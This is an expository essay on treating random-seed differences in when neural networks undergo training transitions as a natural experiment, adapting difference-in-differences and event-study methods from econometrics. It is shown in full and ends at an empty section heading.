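# Using Seed-to-Seed Differences in the Timing of Training Transitions as a Natural Experiment

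## The problem: a sudden change and a longer training run arrive together

In machine learning, a transition is a sudden, lasting change during training in what a neural network can do or how it does it. Researchers also use the terms phase transition, breakthrough and emergence. A network that has just gone through a transition has also trained for longer than it had before, so any new behaviour could come from the transition or from the extra training. Two networks with the same design, data and settings can go through the same transition at different steps if their training runs differ only in the random seed, the number that fixes each run's chance elements. These differences in timing may help researchers separate the effects of the transition from those of longer training.

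A network computes its outputs using a large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start random. At each training step, a program feeds in a batch of examples, measures the error (the loss) and shifts the weights a little to reduce it. The learning rate sets the size of the shift, and many training recipes raise and then lower this rate on a schedule. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learn to predict the next one. Duration here means the number of steps taken, the number of tokens processed and the position in the learning-rate schedule.

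The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, describe models as "snapshots of time-evolving processes" and want researchers to ask why a model developed a behaviour, as well as why it produces a given output today. Checkpoints are the main material for answering the first question.

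### Grokking, induction heads and a rule of grammar

Grokking is generalization that arrives long after a network has fitted its training examples. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on half of the table for division modulo 97, where numbers wrap round after 96, and tested it on the other half. Each number appeared as an arbitrary symbol. The network answered the training half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps, but it made very little progress on the other half until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to get nearly all of it right. In *A Survey on Grokking*, Bertolotti and Cazzola (2026) divide the process into memorization, a plateau and generalization, and report conflicting findings about what drives generalization.

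Attention heads are the components of a language model that determine which earlier tokens it draws on at each point in a text. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Given "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it makes "sat" more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) found in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that these heads form abruptly early in training. On the opening of *Harry Potter*, their model became much better after this transition at completing "The Durs" with "leys", a sequence that had already appeared in the passage. It became worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

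Out-of-distribution generalization is success on inputs that differ systematically from the training data. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained networks to turn statements into questions. In "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so a rule that moves either to the front gives the right answer. Both rules work for all the training questions, but they give different answers on the test sentences. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while moving the main one produces the correct question, "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" A network can therefore score 100% on sentences like those in training and either 0% or 100% on the new ones, depending on which rule it has learned.

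To compare runs, a researcher has to date the transition in each one. The onset, written τ, is the step at which a run first meets a stated criterion. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, use the first step at which the correct next token becomes the model's top prediction, for example "9" after the string "1 … 9 1 … 8". Since they could test only saved checkpoints, they placed the onset halfway between the last failure and the first success. With checkpoints 1,000 steps apart, this estimate can be off by up to 500 steps in either direction. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (2026) uses a stricter criterion, requiring at least 50% accuracy at three or more consecutive checkpoints to guard against a lucky reading. The choice of criterion matters because, in the division experiment,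 accuracy could first depart from chance hundreds of thousands of steps before it reached 99%. Qin and colleagues also found runs whose accuracy on the new sentences kept swinging up and down, so a first crossing would not mark a lasting change.

### Why before and after is not enough

Suppose a researcher has one run, knows its onset, and compares a checkpoint from before with one from after. A real case shows the trouble. van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, studied 50 training runs of small language models, ten seeds at each of five sizes. Somewhere between steps 100 and 1,000 the models began to learn gender agreement, the rule that calls for "herself" after a woman's name. In the same stretch they swung to a strong preference for male identifier words. Perhaps learning the grammar brought the bias with it. Perhaps the bias comes from reading more text and would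 have appeared without the grammar. Or some third change inside the network may have produced both. All three stories predict the same pair of checkpoints, unbiased at step 100 and biased at step 1,000. (The bias benchmarks are also rather unreliable, as van der Wal and colleagues point out, so the case illustrates the problem better than it establishes any effect.)

Some properties change with training duration alone. Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking of Hierarchical Structure in Vanilla Transformers*, trained networks of several depths on the question task and tracked the overall size of the weights and how narrowly attention concentrates on a few tokens. Both grew at every depth they examined, including depths at which the networks never learned the right rule. Anyone who looked only at a successful run would find larger weights after the transition than before it, and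 might well attribute the increase to the transition.

More frequent checkpoints help up to a point. Two changes within the same hundred steps are stronger evidence of a connection than two within the same ten thousand. In the models that Olsson and colleagues studied, in-context learning (the improvement in prediction as the model gets further into a text) rose sharply between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, exactly when the induction heads formed, and no scheduled change in the learning rate coincided with it. They still did not call this proof, partly because they had only about 15 checkpoints for their large models. A more general advance, such as learning to make successive layers work together, could also have produced the heads and, separately, other mechanisms that help with prediction in context.

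When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from small trained models, in-context learning fell steeply. This is good evidence about what the heads do in those models, but it is no evidence that the heads' formation caused another trait, such as a bias, that appeared in the same training window. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, cites Naomi Saphra's argument that analyzing only the final checkpoint can lead researchers to mistake a structure's function or origin.

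### What the seed changes

A seed initializes the pseudo-random number generator that a training program uses to make random choices. The most important of these are the initial weights and the order of the training data, but papers differ in which of them the seed controls. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) uses the seed to set both in one group of experiments, and only the initial weights in the others, where every run reads the data in the same order. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) uses a "train seed" for the weights and a separate "data seed" for the shuffling. With five models per condition, the standard deviation of the final loss was about 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Varying either one alone produced nearly as much variation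 in final loss as varying both, but transition onsets might behave differently.

Hardware adds some randomness that no seed controls. Computers round their results, so the sum of a long list of numbers depends slightly on the order of addition. Graphics processors split such sums into parts, compute the parts in parallel, and do not always combine them in the same order. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reviews the consequences for machine learning. According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), software settings can force a fixed order on one type of processor but not across types.

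Such tiny discrepancies grow during training. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) changed a single initial weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent, and the resulting models varied about as much as models that differed in any other random factor. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) removed all other randomness from training and disturbed one weight in one of two identical networks. The two networks reliably reached different solutions if the disturbance came early in training, but not if it came later. A run repeated with the same seed on another machine may therefore reach its transition at a somewhat different step. This does little harm here, since it is one more source of accidental differences in timing.

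### Two runs at step 7,500

Economists have long used such accidents. *Natural experiments help answer important questions* (2021), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' account of that year's economics prize, describes natural experiments as "situations arising in real life that resemble randomised experiments". In the early 1990s New Jersey raised its minimum hourly wage from $4.25 to $5.05. Comparing employment in New Jersey before and after the rise would have mixed the effect of the new wage with the effects of other changes in the economy. David Card and Alan Krueger therefore compared fast-food restaurants there with restaurants just across the border in eastern Pennsylvania, where the minimum wage had not changed, and found that the increase had no effect on the number of employees.

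Training the same recipe with different seeds can provide a control. Suppose run A starts its transition at step 6,000 and run B starts at step 9,000. At step 7,500, both have trained equally long, but A is 1,500 steps past the start of its transition and B is 1,500 steps short of its own. B can then serve as a control for A because it hasn't changed yet.

Suppose, using invented figures, that both runs show an unwanted behaviour in 10% of tests at step 5,000, and that by step 7,500 the rate is 30% in run A and 22% in run B. Without run B as a control, the transition would seem to have raised the rate by 20 points. But the rate rose by 12 points in run B, which had not yet gone through the transition, so only 8 points are left for the transition to explain. A difference of 8 points between two runs could easily be chance, or run A may learn everything faster than run B, including the unwanted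 behaviour. The comparison also works only for the 3,000 steps between step 6,000, when run A changes, and step 9,000, when run B does.

Econometricians call this subtraction difference-in-differences. In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci and colleagues (2024) applied it to language-model checkpoints to measure memorization. They compared the change in a model's performance on examples it had trained on with the change on examples it had not. They compared examples within one model, whereas seed timing requires comparing whole runs.

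### What "equally long" holds fixed

The models in *PolyPythias* make the phrase concrete. Every run processes 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, and every run follows the same learning-rate schedule, a short warm-up and then a slow decline. If A and B were two of these runs, each would have processed about 15.7 billion tokens by step 7,500, and each would be training at the same learning rate. A before-and-after comparison inside a single run cannot offer the second of these, because its later checkpoint always sits further along the schedule. (Grokking experiments sometimes avoid the issue: Power and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after the first ten updates.)

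By step 7,500, the two runs would have trained on mostly different text. That step is about 5% of the way through the full run of 143,000 steps, which covers some 300 billion tokens. With independent shuffles, only about one in twenty of the documents that A had seen by then would also have reached B. Even a shared document would appear in a different sequence in each run, because the training software shuffles documents before packing them into sequences. In the grokking experiments, Power and colleagues drew a new random set of training equations for each run, so two runs could differ in which equations they had seen even by the end of training.

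How much this matters probably depends on the transition. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) offers some reassurance about induction heads. The examples with the most influence on the heads were spread evenly across training, not clustered around the transition, and the heads kept developing even after the researchers masked 95% of the training samples in the window where they normally form. That fits a slow build-up better than a few decisive documents. The same may not be true of a bias that depends on rare texts. A researcher who worries about this can keep the data order the same in every run and vary only the initial weights, so that any two runs at the same step have trained on exactly the same text. The initial weights still have to differ, because nothing else is left to shift the onset.

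### Seeds as noise and seeds as information

Most researchers who train several seeds treat the differences between them as a nuisance. Biderman and colleagues write that comparing models across seeds implicitly declares the details of each seed to be "noise to be averaged over, not signal to be accounted for". *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a careful example of this practice, describes training one recipe repeatedly with new seeds to find a "noise floor", the spread in results when only the seed changes, so that smaller differences between recipes are not mistaken for discoveries. The spread was about twice as large as the error bar that studies usually report.

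Averaging over seeds is the right way to rank recipes, but it discards the timing of each run's transition. If a skill jumps from 0% to 100% at onset, the average of runs A and B at step 7,500 is 50%, even though one run is at 0% and the other is at 100%. Murty and colleagues write that performance on new sentence structures "increases gradually", but their curves are averages over ten seeds, and ten separate jumps at different steps would look much the same.

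Psychologists met this problem first. In *One Giant Leap for Categorizers*, Smith and Ell (2015) simulated 50 learners who each jumped from guessing to near-perfect answers, but at different points in the session. Their average performance improved gradually. When Smith and Ell aligned the learners' curves at the point where each met a learning criterion, the jump reappeared in the average. In *Slow or sudden*, Moore and Kuchibhotla (2022) recommend the same alignment for animal experiments.

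For training runs, the corresponding clock is time since onset, t − τ. At step 7,500, it is +1,500 for run A and −1,500 for run B. Comparing runs by this clock alone has the original problem, because at onset A has trained for 6,000 steps and B for 9,000. The seed-timing design uses both clocks by comparing runs at the same training step and using each run's onset to identify which have already changed.

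## What a comparison of early and late runs can identify

Econometricians say that data identify an effect if an unlimited amount of such data would pin down its size. To see what runs A and B could identify, let Y_i(t) stand for the outcome of run i at step t, such as the percentage of tests in which it shows an unwanted behaviour, and split that outcome into three parts:

Y_i(t) = a(t) + g(t − τ_i) + u_i(t)

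The effect of duration, a(t), depends only on the step, so it is the same in every run, and it can take any shape. The effect of the transition, g(t − τ_i), depends on the time since onset and is zero before onset. Everything else about the run goes into u_i(t), including its initial weights and the order of its training data.

### Two subtractions

For runs A and B at step 7,500, the model gives

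Y_A(7,500) = a(7,500) + g(1,500) + u_A(7,500)

Y_B(7,500) = a(7,500) + 0 + u_B(7,500)

and subtracting B's line from A's leaves

Y_A(7,500) − Y_B(7,500) = g(1,500) + [u_A(7,500) − u_B(7,500)].

The duration term cancels, so the researcher doesn't need to know how duration affects the behaviour. In the invented figures, the difference of 30 − 22 = 8 points is the transition's effect plus the effect of any other differences between the two runs.

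A further subtraction removes part of that remainder. If run A had shown the behaviour 3 points more often than run B from the first step, 3 of the 8 points would have nothing to do with the transition. Comparing each run's change since step 5,000, instead of its level at step 7,500, removes any such constant gap. This difference-in-differences calculation leaves g(1,500) plus the change in u_A minus the change in u_B over those 2,500 steps.

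The before-and-after figure was 20 points because comparing A at step 5,000 with A at step 7,500 combines a(7,500) − a(5,000) with g(1,500). Comparing A at step 7,500 with B at step 10,500, when each is 1,500 steps past its onset, cancels g and leaves the effect of 3,000 extra steps of training. A set of runs with scattered onsets could therefore measure both g and the effect of extra training, as long as the u terms don't bias the comparisons.

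### The seed is random but the onset is not

Other differences between early and late runs can confound the comparison, even though chance decides which seed a run gets. A researcher who gave half of the seeds one recipe and half another would be running a randomized experiment on the recipes, but researchers don't assign onsets. The onset arises during training, and the seed that made run A change at step 6,000 also set its initial weights, its data order and everything that followed from them.

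Medical researchers meet the same difficulty when they ask why a treatment works. A trial may randomize a drug that lowers blood pressure and find fewer strokes among the patients who took it. This result does not show that the fall in blood pressure prevented the strokes, because patients whose pressure fell a lot may differ in other ways from those whose pressure hardly changed. Blood pressure is the mediator, the variable through which the treatment may work. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, points out that the experiment randomizes the treatment but not the mediator. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) explains that the mediator is generally not random because it is itself an outcome of the intervention. In training runs, the seed corresponds to the drug and the onset to blood pressure.

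A recent study of AI agents shows how easily the two claims can be confused. *Capable but Unreliable* (Lee, 2026) examines 515 cases in which the same model attempted the same task three times, with some successes and some failures. The successful attempts kept closer to the set of tools that most successful runs use. Lee treats this as a natural experiment, arguing that the random seed behind each attempt is independent of how the attempt would turn out. That is plausible for the seed, but it may not hold for the choice of tools. An agent that misreads a file early on might both use unusual tools and fail, even if the unusual tools did no harm. The randomness of the seed cannot rule out such an early mistake. Lee's evidence against one comes from the agents' behaviour, since the gap in tool choice was not detectable in the first half of an attempt.

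### Why the seed fails as an instrument

Economists have a standard way to study a cause that is not random, which is to use a random event that influences it. For example, a college might allot places on a statistics course by lottery, and some winners might never turn up. Keen students attend more, so attendance is not random. But because the lottery is random and can affect exam marks only by getting people onto the course, we can still learn something about the course's effect by comparing the marks of winners and losers. The lottery is called an instrumental variable, and the requirement that it affect the outcome only through the cause being studied is called the exclusion restriction.

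The seed fails the exclusion restriction, even though it resembles such a lottery in being random and shifting the onset. It affects the outcome both through the onset and through u_i(t), which it largely determines. Random assignment does not fix this. *Necessary and Probably Sufficient Test for Finding Valid Instrumental Variables* (2018) simulates this type of invalid instrument, which is randomly assigned but also affects the outcome directly.

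Using the seed as an instrumental variable also creates a mechanical problem. Seed numbers are only labels, so a regression has to give each seed its own indicator variable. With one run per seed, those indicators fit every onset exactly, and the instrumental-variable estimate equals the ordinary comparison of early and late runs. A working instrument would have to delay the transition without changing the rest of the run, which a change of seed does not do.

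### What has to hold, and what breaks it

Without an instrument, the comparison depends on assumptions about the runs. The strongest is that onset is unrelated to every other trait that affects the outcome. Early and late runs would then have the same u on average, and, given many runs, it would be enough to subtract one group's average outcome from the other's at a single step. This assumption would fail if runs differed in speed, the rate at which a run goes through all its learning.

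Difference-in-differences needs only a weaker assumption, called parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues, 2022) defines it as the assumption that, without the treatment (here, the transition), the average outcome in the treated and comparison groups would have changed by the same amount. This allows early runs to be permanently worse than late ones, but not to be getting worse faster for reasons other than the transition. If run A's rate of unwanted behaviour would have risen by 18 points between steps 5,000 and 7,500 even without the transition, while run B's rose by 12, then the transition accounts for only 2 of A's 20 points, but the comparison still gives an estimate of 8.

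Whether trends are parallel can also depend on the scale of measurement. Suppose the rate of the behaviour doubles in every run over some stretch of training. A run that starts at 10% gains 10 percentage points and one that starts at 15% gains 15, so the trends are parallel on a logarithmic scale but diverge in percentage points. Researchers need a reason for the scale they choose, and should preferably choose it before they look at the results.

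The usual check is whether early and late runs were moving together before any of them changed. Roth and colleagues note that this check often has little statistical power, so it may miss a real difference in trends, and that analysing only the data sets that pass introduces its own distortion. The lack of power could be severe with only a handful of seeds. Even if the runs move together before step 6,000, that is weak evidence that they would have continued to do so had none of them changed.

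The model also assumes that g is zero before onset, which econometricians call no anticipation. Abraham and Sun (2018), in *Estimating Dynamic Treatment Effects in Event Studies with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, give the example of households violating this assumption by changing their consumption ahead of a sales tax rise, and they consider the assumption plausible where nobody knows the future. A network has no advance information about its transition, but the assumption can still fail because onset is only the step at which a run meets the researcher's criterion, and a precursor may already be affecting the behaviour by then. Suppose 3 of run B's 22 points at step 7,500 come from a partly formed version of the mechanism. Duration would then account for only 9 points of run B's rise, and the transition's true effect on run A would be 11 points, assuming no precursor had affected run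 A's baseline at step 5,000.

*Revisiting Event Study Designs* (Borusyak, Jaravel and Spiess, 2021) describes a simple remedy, moving every event date earlier by the length of the suspected anticipation. This leaves fewer controls, because each run stops counting as unchanged sooner. If the researcher moves both onsets 1,000 steps earlier, to 5,000 and 8,000, run B can still serve as a control at step 7,500, but the baseline must come from before step 5,000. With a shift of 2,000 steps, run B's onset becomes 7,000, so it can no longer serve as a control at step 7,500.

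The transition must also be the same event in every run. On the usual schedule, late runs go through it at a lower learning rate. The difference is tiny between onsets at steps 6,000 and 9,000 of a 143,000-step schedule, but large between onsets at steps 20,000 and 100,000. Two papers suggest that position on the schedule matters. *EvoLM* (Qi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) trained more than 100 language models and studied only the final checkpoint of each, because checkpoints saved before the learning rate has finished falling may perform below their potential. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci and colleagues) found that the immediate effect of training on a batch of text rose and fell with the learning rate. If the effect of a transition also depends on the learning rate, there is no single g to estimate, and an average over early and late runs describes neither group. Runs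 might also meet the same criterion by building different mechanisms.

Selective stopping of runs can make a transition appear to have an effect when it has none. Suppose a laboratory stops unpromising runs to save money but spares any run that has already gone through the transition. Among both changed and unchanged runs, half are promising and show the unwanted behaviour in 14% of tests, while the other half are unpromising and show it in 30%. The transition does nothing, so both groups would average 22% if every run were kept. But because the laboratory has stopped the unpromising unchanged runs, the remaining controls average 14%, and the transition appears to add 8 percentage points. To avoid this, a researcher has to keep every seed, including those that never change, and set the rule for stopping a run without reference to its transition.

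Economists' methods require that treating one unit does not affect another. This can fail in economics, since a higher minimum wage in one state may well draw workers across the border. It is fairly safe to assume for separate training runs. However, a run may go through several transitions, and one that has not yet formed induction heads may already have learned a rule of grammar. *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Events* (2024) addresses this by using as controls only units that neither event has reached. The changed runs must still be handled separately, since some of them will have gone through both transitions.

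### Duration, onset and time since onset

Even with all the right runs, three quantities in the design are tied together by arithmetic:

duration = onset + time since onset

At step 7,500, run A is 1,500 steps past its transition at step 6,000, while run B is 1,500 steps short of its transition at step 9,000. In each run, any two of these quantities determine the third: the current step, the transition step, and the number of steps before or after the transition.

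Demographers have argued for decades over the same equation, age = period − cohort. Tuberculosis deaths may change because people are growing older (age), because something happened in a particular year (period), or because people born at different times differ (cohort). *Analyzing Age-Period-Cohort Data* (Fosse and Winship, 2019) reviews the literature. If we treat a training run's onset as its birth, time since onset is its age, the training step is the period, and the onset step is the cohort.

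The identity prevents anyone from separating straight-line effects of all three. Suppose the outcome rises by α for every thousand steps since onset, by π for every thousand steps of duration, and by γ for every thousand steps by which the onset comes later. Now add any number ν to α, subtract ν from π and add ν to γ. With t and τ in thousands of steps, every prediction changes by

ν(t − τ) − νt + ντ = 0.

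So the new slopes fit the data exactly as well as the old ones. For example, one researcher might think that the behaviour rises by 2 points per thousand steps of duration and that the transition is irrelevant. Another might think that duration is irrelevant, that the behaviour rises by 2 points per thousand steps since onset, and that late-changing runs start out 2 points higher for each thousand steps of delay. At step 7,500, the first account predicts 15 points for both runs. The second predicts 3 + 12 = 15 for run A and −3 + 18 = 15 for run B. More seeds would not help distinguish the two accounts, because their predictions are identical for every possible run at every step.

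Fosse and Winship also work out what partial data measure. Following one cohort over time gives α + π, the age and period effects combined. This corresponds to comparing one run before and after its transition. Comparing cohorts at one moment gives α − γ, the age effect minus the cohort effect. For training runs, this means that a comparison at a single step holds training duration fixed but cannot show whether early changers differ because they have had the transition for longer or because they are the kind of run that changes early.

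This problem affects only the straight-line parts. Fosse and Winship stress that the data identify departures from a straight line, so a jump or bend that comes at onset in every run, whenever onset falls, is informative. Sudden transitions are therefore promising, much more so than a slow, steady drift in behaviour. Assuming that g is zero before onset then identifies the straight-line parts. In the second researcher's account, the transition lowers run B's outcome by 3 points at a step before B has gone through it, so anyone who makes this assumption can reject that account.

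Borusyak and colleagues prove the corresponding result for event studies. If every unit eventually receives the treatment, and the analyst allows effects at all times before and after it, the data cannot determine the linear trend in those effects. In their example, the outcomes of two units rise in parallel straight lines, with one unit treated in period 2 and the other in period 4. These data fit two explanations equally well. The treatment may have had no effect while both units followed a common upward trend, or the outcomes may consist entirely of the treatment's effects and anticipation of it, since each unit's outcome equals the number of periods since its treatment.

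### Controls that have not changed yet

When units receive a treatment at different times, econometricians speak of staggered difference-in-differences. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, build it up from small pieces. For each group of units that received the treatment at the same time, and for each later date, they estimate a separate effect. Applied to training runs, the calculation for the runs with onset τ, at step t, goes as follows:

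1. Take each run's outcome at step t and subtract its outcome at the last checkpoint before τ.
2. Average these changes over the runs with onset τ.
3. Calculate the same average change, between the same two checkpoints, for the runs whose onset is later than t.
4. Subtract the average in step 3 from the average in step 2.

Each run may have a different onset, so a researcher would group onsets into bands, perhaps of 1,000 steps. Callaway and Sant'Anna mostly use units that are never treated as controls, but they note that units not yet treated can be used instead if every unit is eventually treated. The researcher can then average the separate effects by time since onset, or compare them to see whether late transitions have different effects from early ones.

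Fewer controls remain as training goes on, a point that *Beyond Parallel Trends* (2025) makes about staggered designs in general. If a third run, C, changes at step 12,000, then run A has two controls at step 7,500, only run C at step 10,000, and none from step 12,000. The three runs can therefore show the effect of A's transition for just under 6,000 steps after onset, but they cannot show the effect of C's at all. The last controls are also the runs that change latest, and these may be unusual in other ways.

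Economists used to keep already-treated units as controls, which here would mean keeping run A after it has settled into its new state. They usually ran one regression on all the data, with a constant for each unit, a constant for each date and a single number for the treatment's effect. Goodman-Bacon (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing*, proved that this number is a weighted average of all the possible comparisons between two groups, including those that use an already-treated group as the control for a later-treated one.

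This comparison is sound if the transition's full effect arrives at once and then stays constant, but it is misleading if the effect keeps growing. For example, if training duration has no effect of its own and the unwanted behaviour rises by 4 points per thousand steps after onset, runs A and B both gain 8 points between steps 9,000 and 11,000, each because of its own transition. Using A as the control then gives an estimated effect of zero for B's transition, even though that transition raised the behaviour by 8 points.

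The error can even reverse the sign of the estimate. Borusyak and colleagues give an example with two units and three periods, where unit A starts treatment in period 2 and unit B in period 3. The regression estimate equals A's effect in period 2, plus half of B's effect in period 3, minus half of A's effect in period 3. If the effect is 2 points in the first period of treatment and 8 points in the next, the estimate is 2 + 1 − 4 = −1, even though every true effect is positive.

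This happens in real data. Goodman-Bacon re-analysed a study of American states that introduced unilateral divorce at different times. The regression estimated that the reform led to about 3 fewer suicides per million women, but the average effect after the reform was closer to 5 fewer. Abraham and Sun found that the conventional regression gave the wrong sign for the effect of a hospital stay on older patients' medical spending.

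Abraham and Sun show that even with a separate term for each period before and after the event, the estimate for one period can pick up effects from other periods if early and late groups respond differently. A test for differences before onset may therefore give a false alarm or miss a real problem. *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions* (2021) finds that this mixing can persist even when the timing of the treatment is random. Researchers would thus have to choose controls carefully even if they knew that onsets were random across seeds.

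Borusyak and colleagues offer an alternative that uses more of the data. They fit the unit and date constants on untreated observations only, use them to predict what each treated unit would have done without the treatment, and subtract the prediction from the observed outcome. In their simulations, the estimates from competing methods had standard deviations 1.3 to 3.6 times as large. The added precision is useful when every additional observation requires a training run, but the method relies on parallel trends over the whole period, not just around each onset.

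### The same method on batches of training text

Lesci and colleagues studied memorization by applying the Callaway and Sant'Anna method to the Pythia models, a public suite with saved checkpoints in eight sizes from 70 million to 12 billion weights. Their treated units are batches of training text, not seeds. The treatment is the step at which the model trains on a batch, and the outcome is the log probability the model assigns to the text. They define memorization as the difference between that outcome and what it would have been had the model not trained on the batch.

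One study tracked about 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 held-out sequences across 96 checkpoints, grouping the training sequences into bands of 1,000 steps. The held-out sequences served as a never-treated control. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and the smallest model showed no lasting memorization. On average, lasting memorization levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model had read the text, and many batches had no detectable effect by the end of the first pass through the data.

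In this application, the training program shuffles the data, so the model reads each sequence at a random time, and early and late batches do not otherwise differ on average. The onset of a transition is not guaranteed to be random across seeds, so early and late runs may differ in other ways.

Subtracting a baseline removes constant differences but adds the baseline's noise. Lesci and colleagues show that the subtraction reduces the variance of the estimate only if the correlation ρ between the outcomes before and after is above 0.5. With equal variances, the subtraction multiplies the variance by 2(1 − ρ), which is 0.2 at a correlation of 0.9 and 1.6 at a correlation of 0.2. This result applies directly to comparing early and late runs, so a run's behaviour at step 5,000 is a useful baseline if it predicts the behaviour at step 7,500 well, and otherwise makes the estimate noisier.

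### Comparing two onsets

When a behaviour appears abruptly enough to have its own onset, a simpler test is available. For each seed, the researcher records the onsets of the transition, τ_i, and the behaviour, b_i, and fits a straight line that predicts b_i from τ_i.

If the behaviour follows the transition after a fixed lag L, then b_i = τ_i + L, and the line of b_i against τ_i has a slope of 1. A seed whose transition comes 1,000 steps later will also show the behaviour 1,000 steps later. If the behaviour instead appears after a fixed amount of training D, then b_i = D for every seed, and the slope is 0.

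The table gives six invented seeds and two invented behaviours.

| Seed | Onset of transition | Onset of behaviour P | Onset of behaviour Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 | 7,200 | 10,100 |
| 2 | 6,000 | 7,900 | 9,800 |
| 3 | 7,000 | 9,100 | 10,300 |
| 4 | 9,000 | 10,800 | 9,700 |
| 5 | 10,000 | 12,300 | 9,900 |
| 6 | 11,000 | 12,700 | 10,200 |
| Average | 8,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |

Each run has two onsets, the transition's and the behaviour's, and each onset deviates from its average across runs. The slope is the sum of the products of these two deviations, divided by the sum of the squared transition deviations. In thousands of steps, the transition deviations are −3, −2, −1, 1, 2 and 3, and their squares sum to 28. For behaviour P the products sum to 27.0, so the slope is 27.0 / 28 = 0.96, which means P's onset follows the transition. For behaviour Q the products sum to −0.1, so the slope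 is practically 0, which means Q's onset follows the duration of training.

Both behaviours appear at step 10,000 on average, 2,000 steps after the average transition, so neither a single typical run nor the averages over seeds could distinguish them. In seeds 5 and 6, behaviour Q appears before the transition, so the transition cannot be necessary for it.

A slope near 1 is still a correlation, because the seed influences when both the transition and the behaviour appear. Slower learning throughout a run could delay both onsets, or a shared precursor could cause the transition and the behaviour separately.

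Intermediate slopes are harder to interpret. A slope of 0.5 might mean that the transition and duration both contribute, or that the behaviour follows the transition in some seeds and not in others. Errors in measuring τ_i might also flatten the line. When checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart and the true onsets have a standard deviation of 500 steps, dating each transition to the midpoint between checkpoints shrinks a true slope of 1 to about 0.75, if the errors in the two onsets are unrelated. Stopping the runs too soon also pulls the slope towards 0, because seeds with a late transition then stay in the sample only if the behaviour followed unusually fast.

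## Small models trained with many seeds: grokking and out-of-distribution generalization

The slope test and the comparison of runs A and B both need seeds whose onsets differ by more than the error in dating them. A common measure of this spread is the coefficient of variation (CV), the standard deviation of the onsets divided by their mean. Suppose the onsets follow a bell curve with a mean of step 7,500, halfway between run A's 6,000 and run B's 9,000. Fewer than one pair of runs in a thousand would be as far apart as A and B if the CV were 8%, compared with more than a third of pairs if it were 31%. Both CVs come from experiments on networks small enough to train many times.

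### Forty seeds and a map of training

In *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023) trained networks from 40 random seeds on each of several tasks. In one, a one-layer transformer (the type of network behind today's language models) was trained on addition modulo 113. In another, sparse parity, a simpler network must learn which three of 40 input bits determine the answer. Both tasks produce grokking. Hu and colleagues dated each run by the first step at which its accuracy on held-out examples exceeded 90%. On modular addition, some runs reached this threshold thousands of epochs (passes through the training data) before others.

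To see how slow and fast runs differed, they calculated 14 summary statistics of the weights at each checkpoint, such as their overall size and variance. They then fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that a series of measurements comes from a system moving between a few unobserved states, and used it to describe each run as a path through those states. On modular addition, all the runs started in state 1 and reached low loss in state 3. Some went there directly, and others went through state 2 first or through state 5 and then state 2. The paths separated soon after memorization. On the direct path, the overall size of the weights fell by 1.68 standard deviations, while on the slower paths it first fell by either 0.59 or 2.08.

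Hu and colleagues call a state a detour if some runs converge without visiting it and runs that spend longer in it converge later. They predicted convergence time from the share of each run spent in each state, with an R² (the proportion of variation explained) of 0.977 on modular addition and 0.961 on sparse parity. However, those shares cover the whole run, including the time after convergence, so a run that generalizes late will almost inevitably spend a smaller share of its time in the final state. Hu and colleagues point out that they are not forecasting convergence from early checkpoints. The paths do show that late runs differ from early ones in more than timing, because their weights had already moved differently soon after memorization. That difference might affect other behaviours too.

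### The spread belongs to the set-up

When Hu and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image network, to sort photographs into 100 categories, however, all 40 runs followed one path, and training was smooth. Two features of ResNet18 make training stable. Normalization layers keep the signals passing between layers within a steady range, and residual connections let a signal skip a layer and be added to that layer's output.

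When Hu and colleagues removed both features, runs with different seeds took different paths. Twenty-nine runs took one path, with an average convergence step of 3,530 ± 460, and 12 took the other, with an average of 7,260 ± 3,010. (The counts add up to 41 because a run could take both paths.) The threshold for convergence was 40% accuracy because the weakened network never became very accurate.

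Hu and colleagues also tried the reverse, and it worked. Their transformer for modular addition had no normalization layers because they were replicating an earlier experiment that had left them out. When they added the layers and reduced the batch size (the caption to their results mentions a lower learning rate instead), the network converged about 30 times faster. Every seed now followed the same path at nearly the same pace, so the timing of the transition barely varied. The network still memorized before it generalized, but the gap was much smaller. Since they changed two things at once, we can't tell which mattered more.

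So the same arithmetic task can produce a wide spread of onset times across seeds or almost none, depending on the setup. Engineers add normalization and residual connections to make training faster and more reliable, but a reliable setup may leave little variation in timing to use as a natural experiment. A researcher could remove those features to get more variation, but would then be studying a network of little practical use.

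### From 8% to 71%

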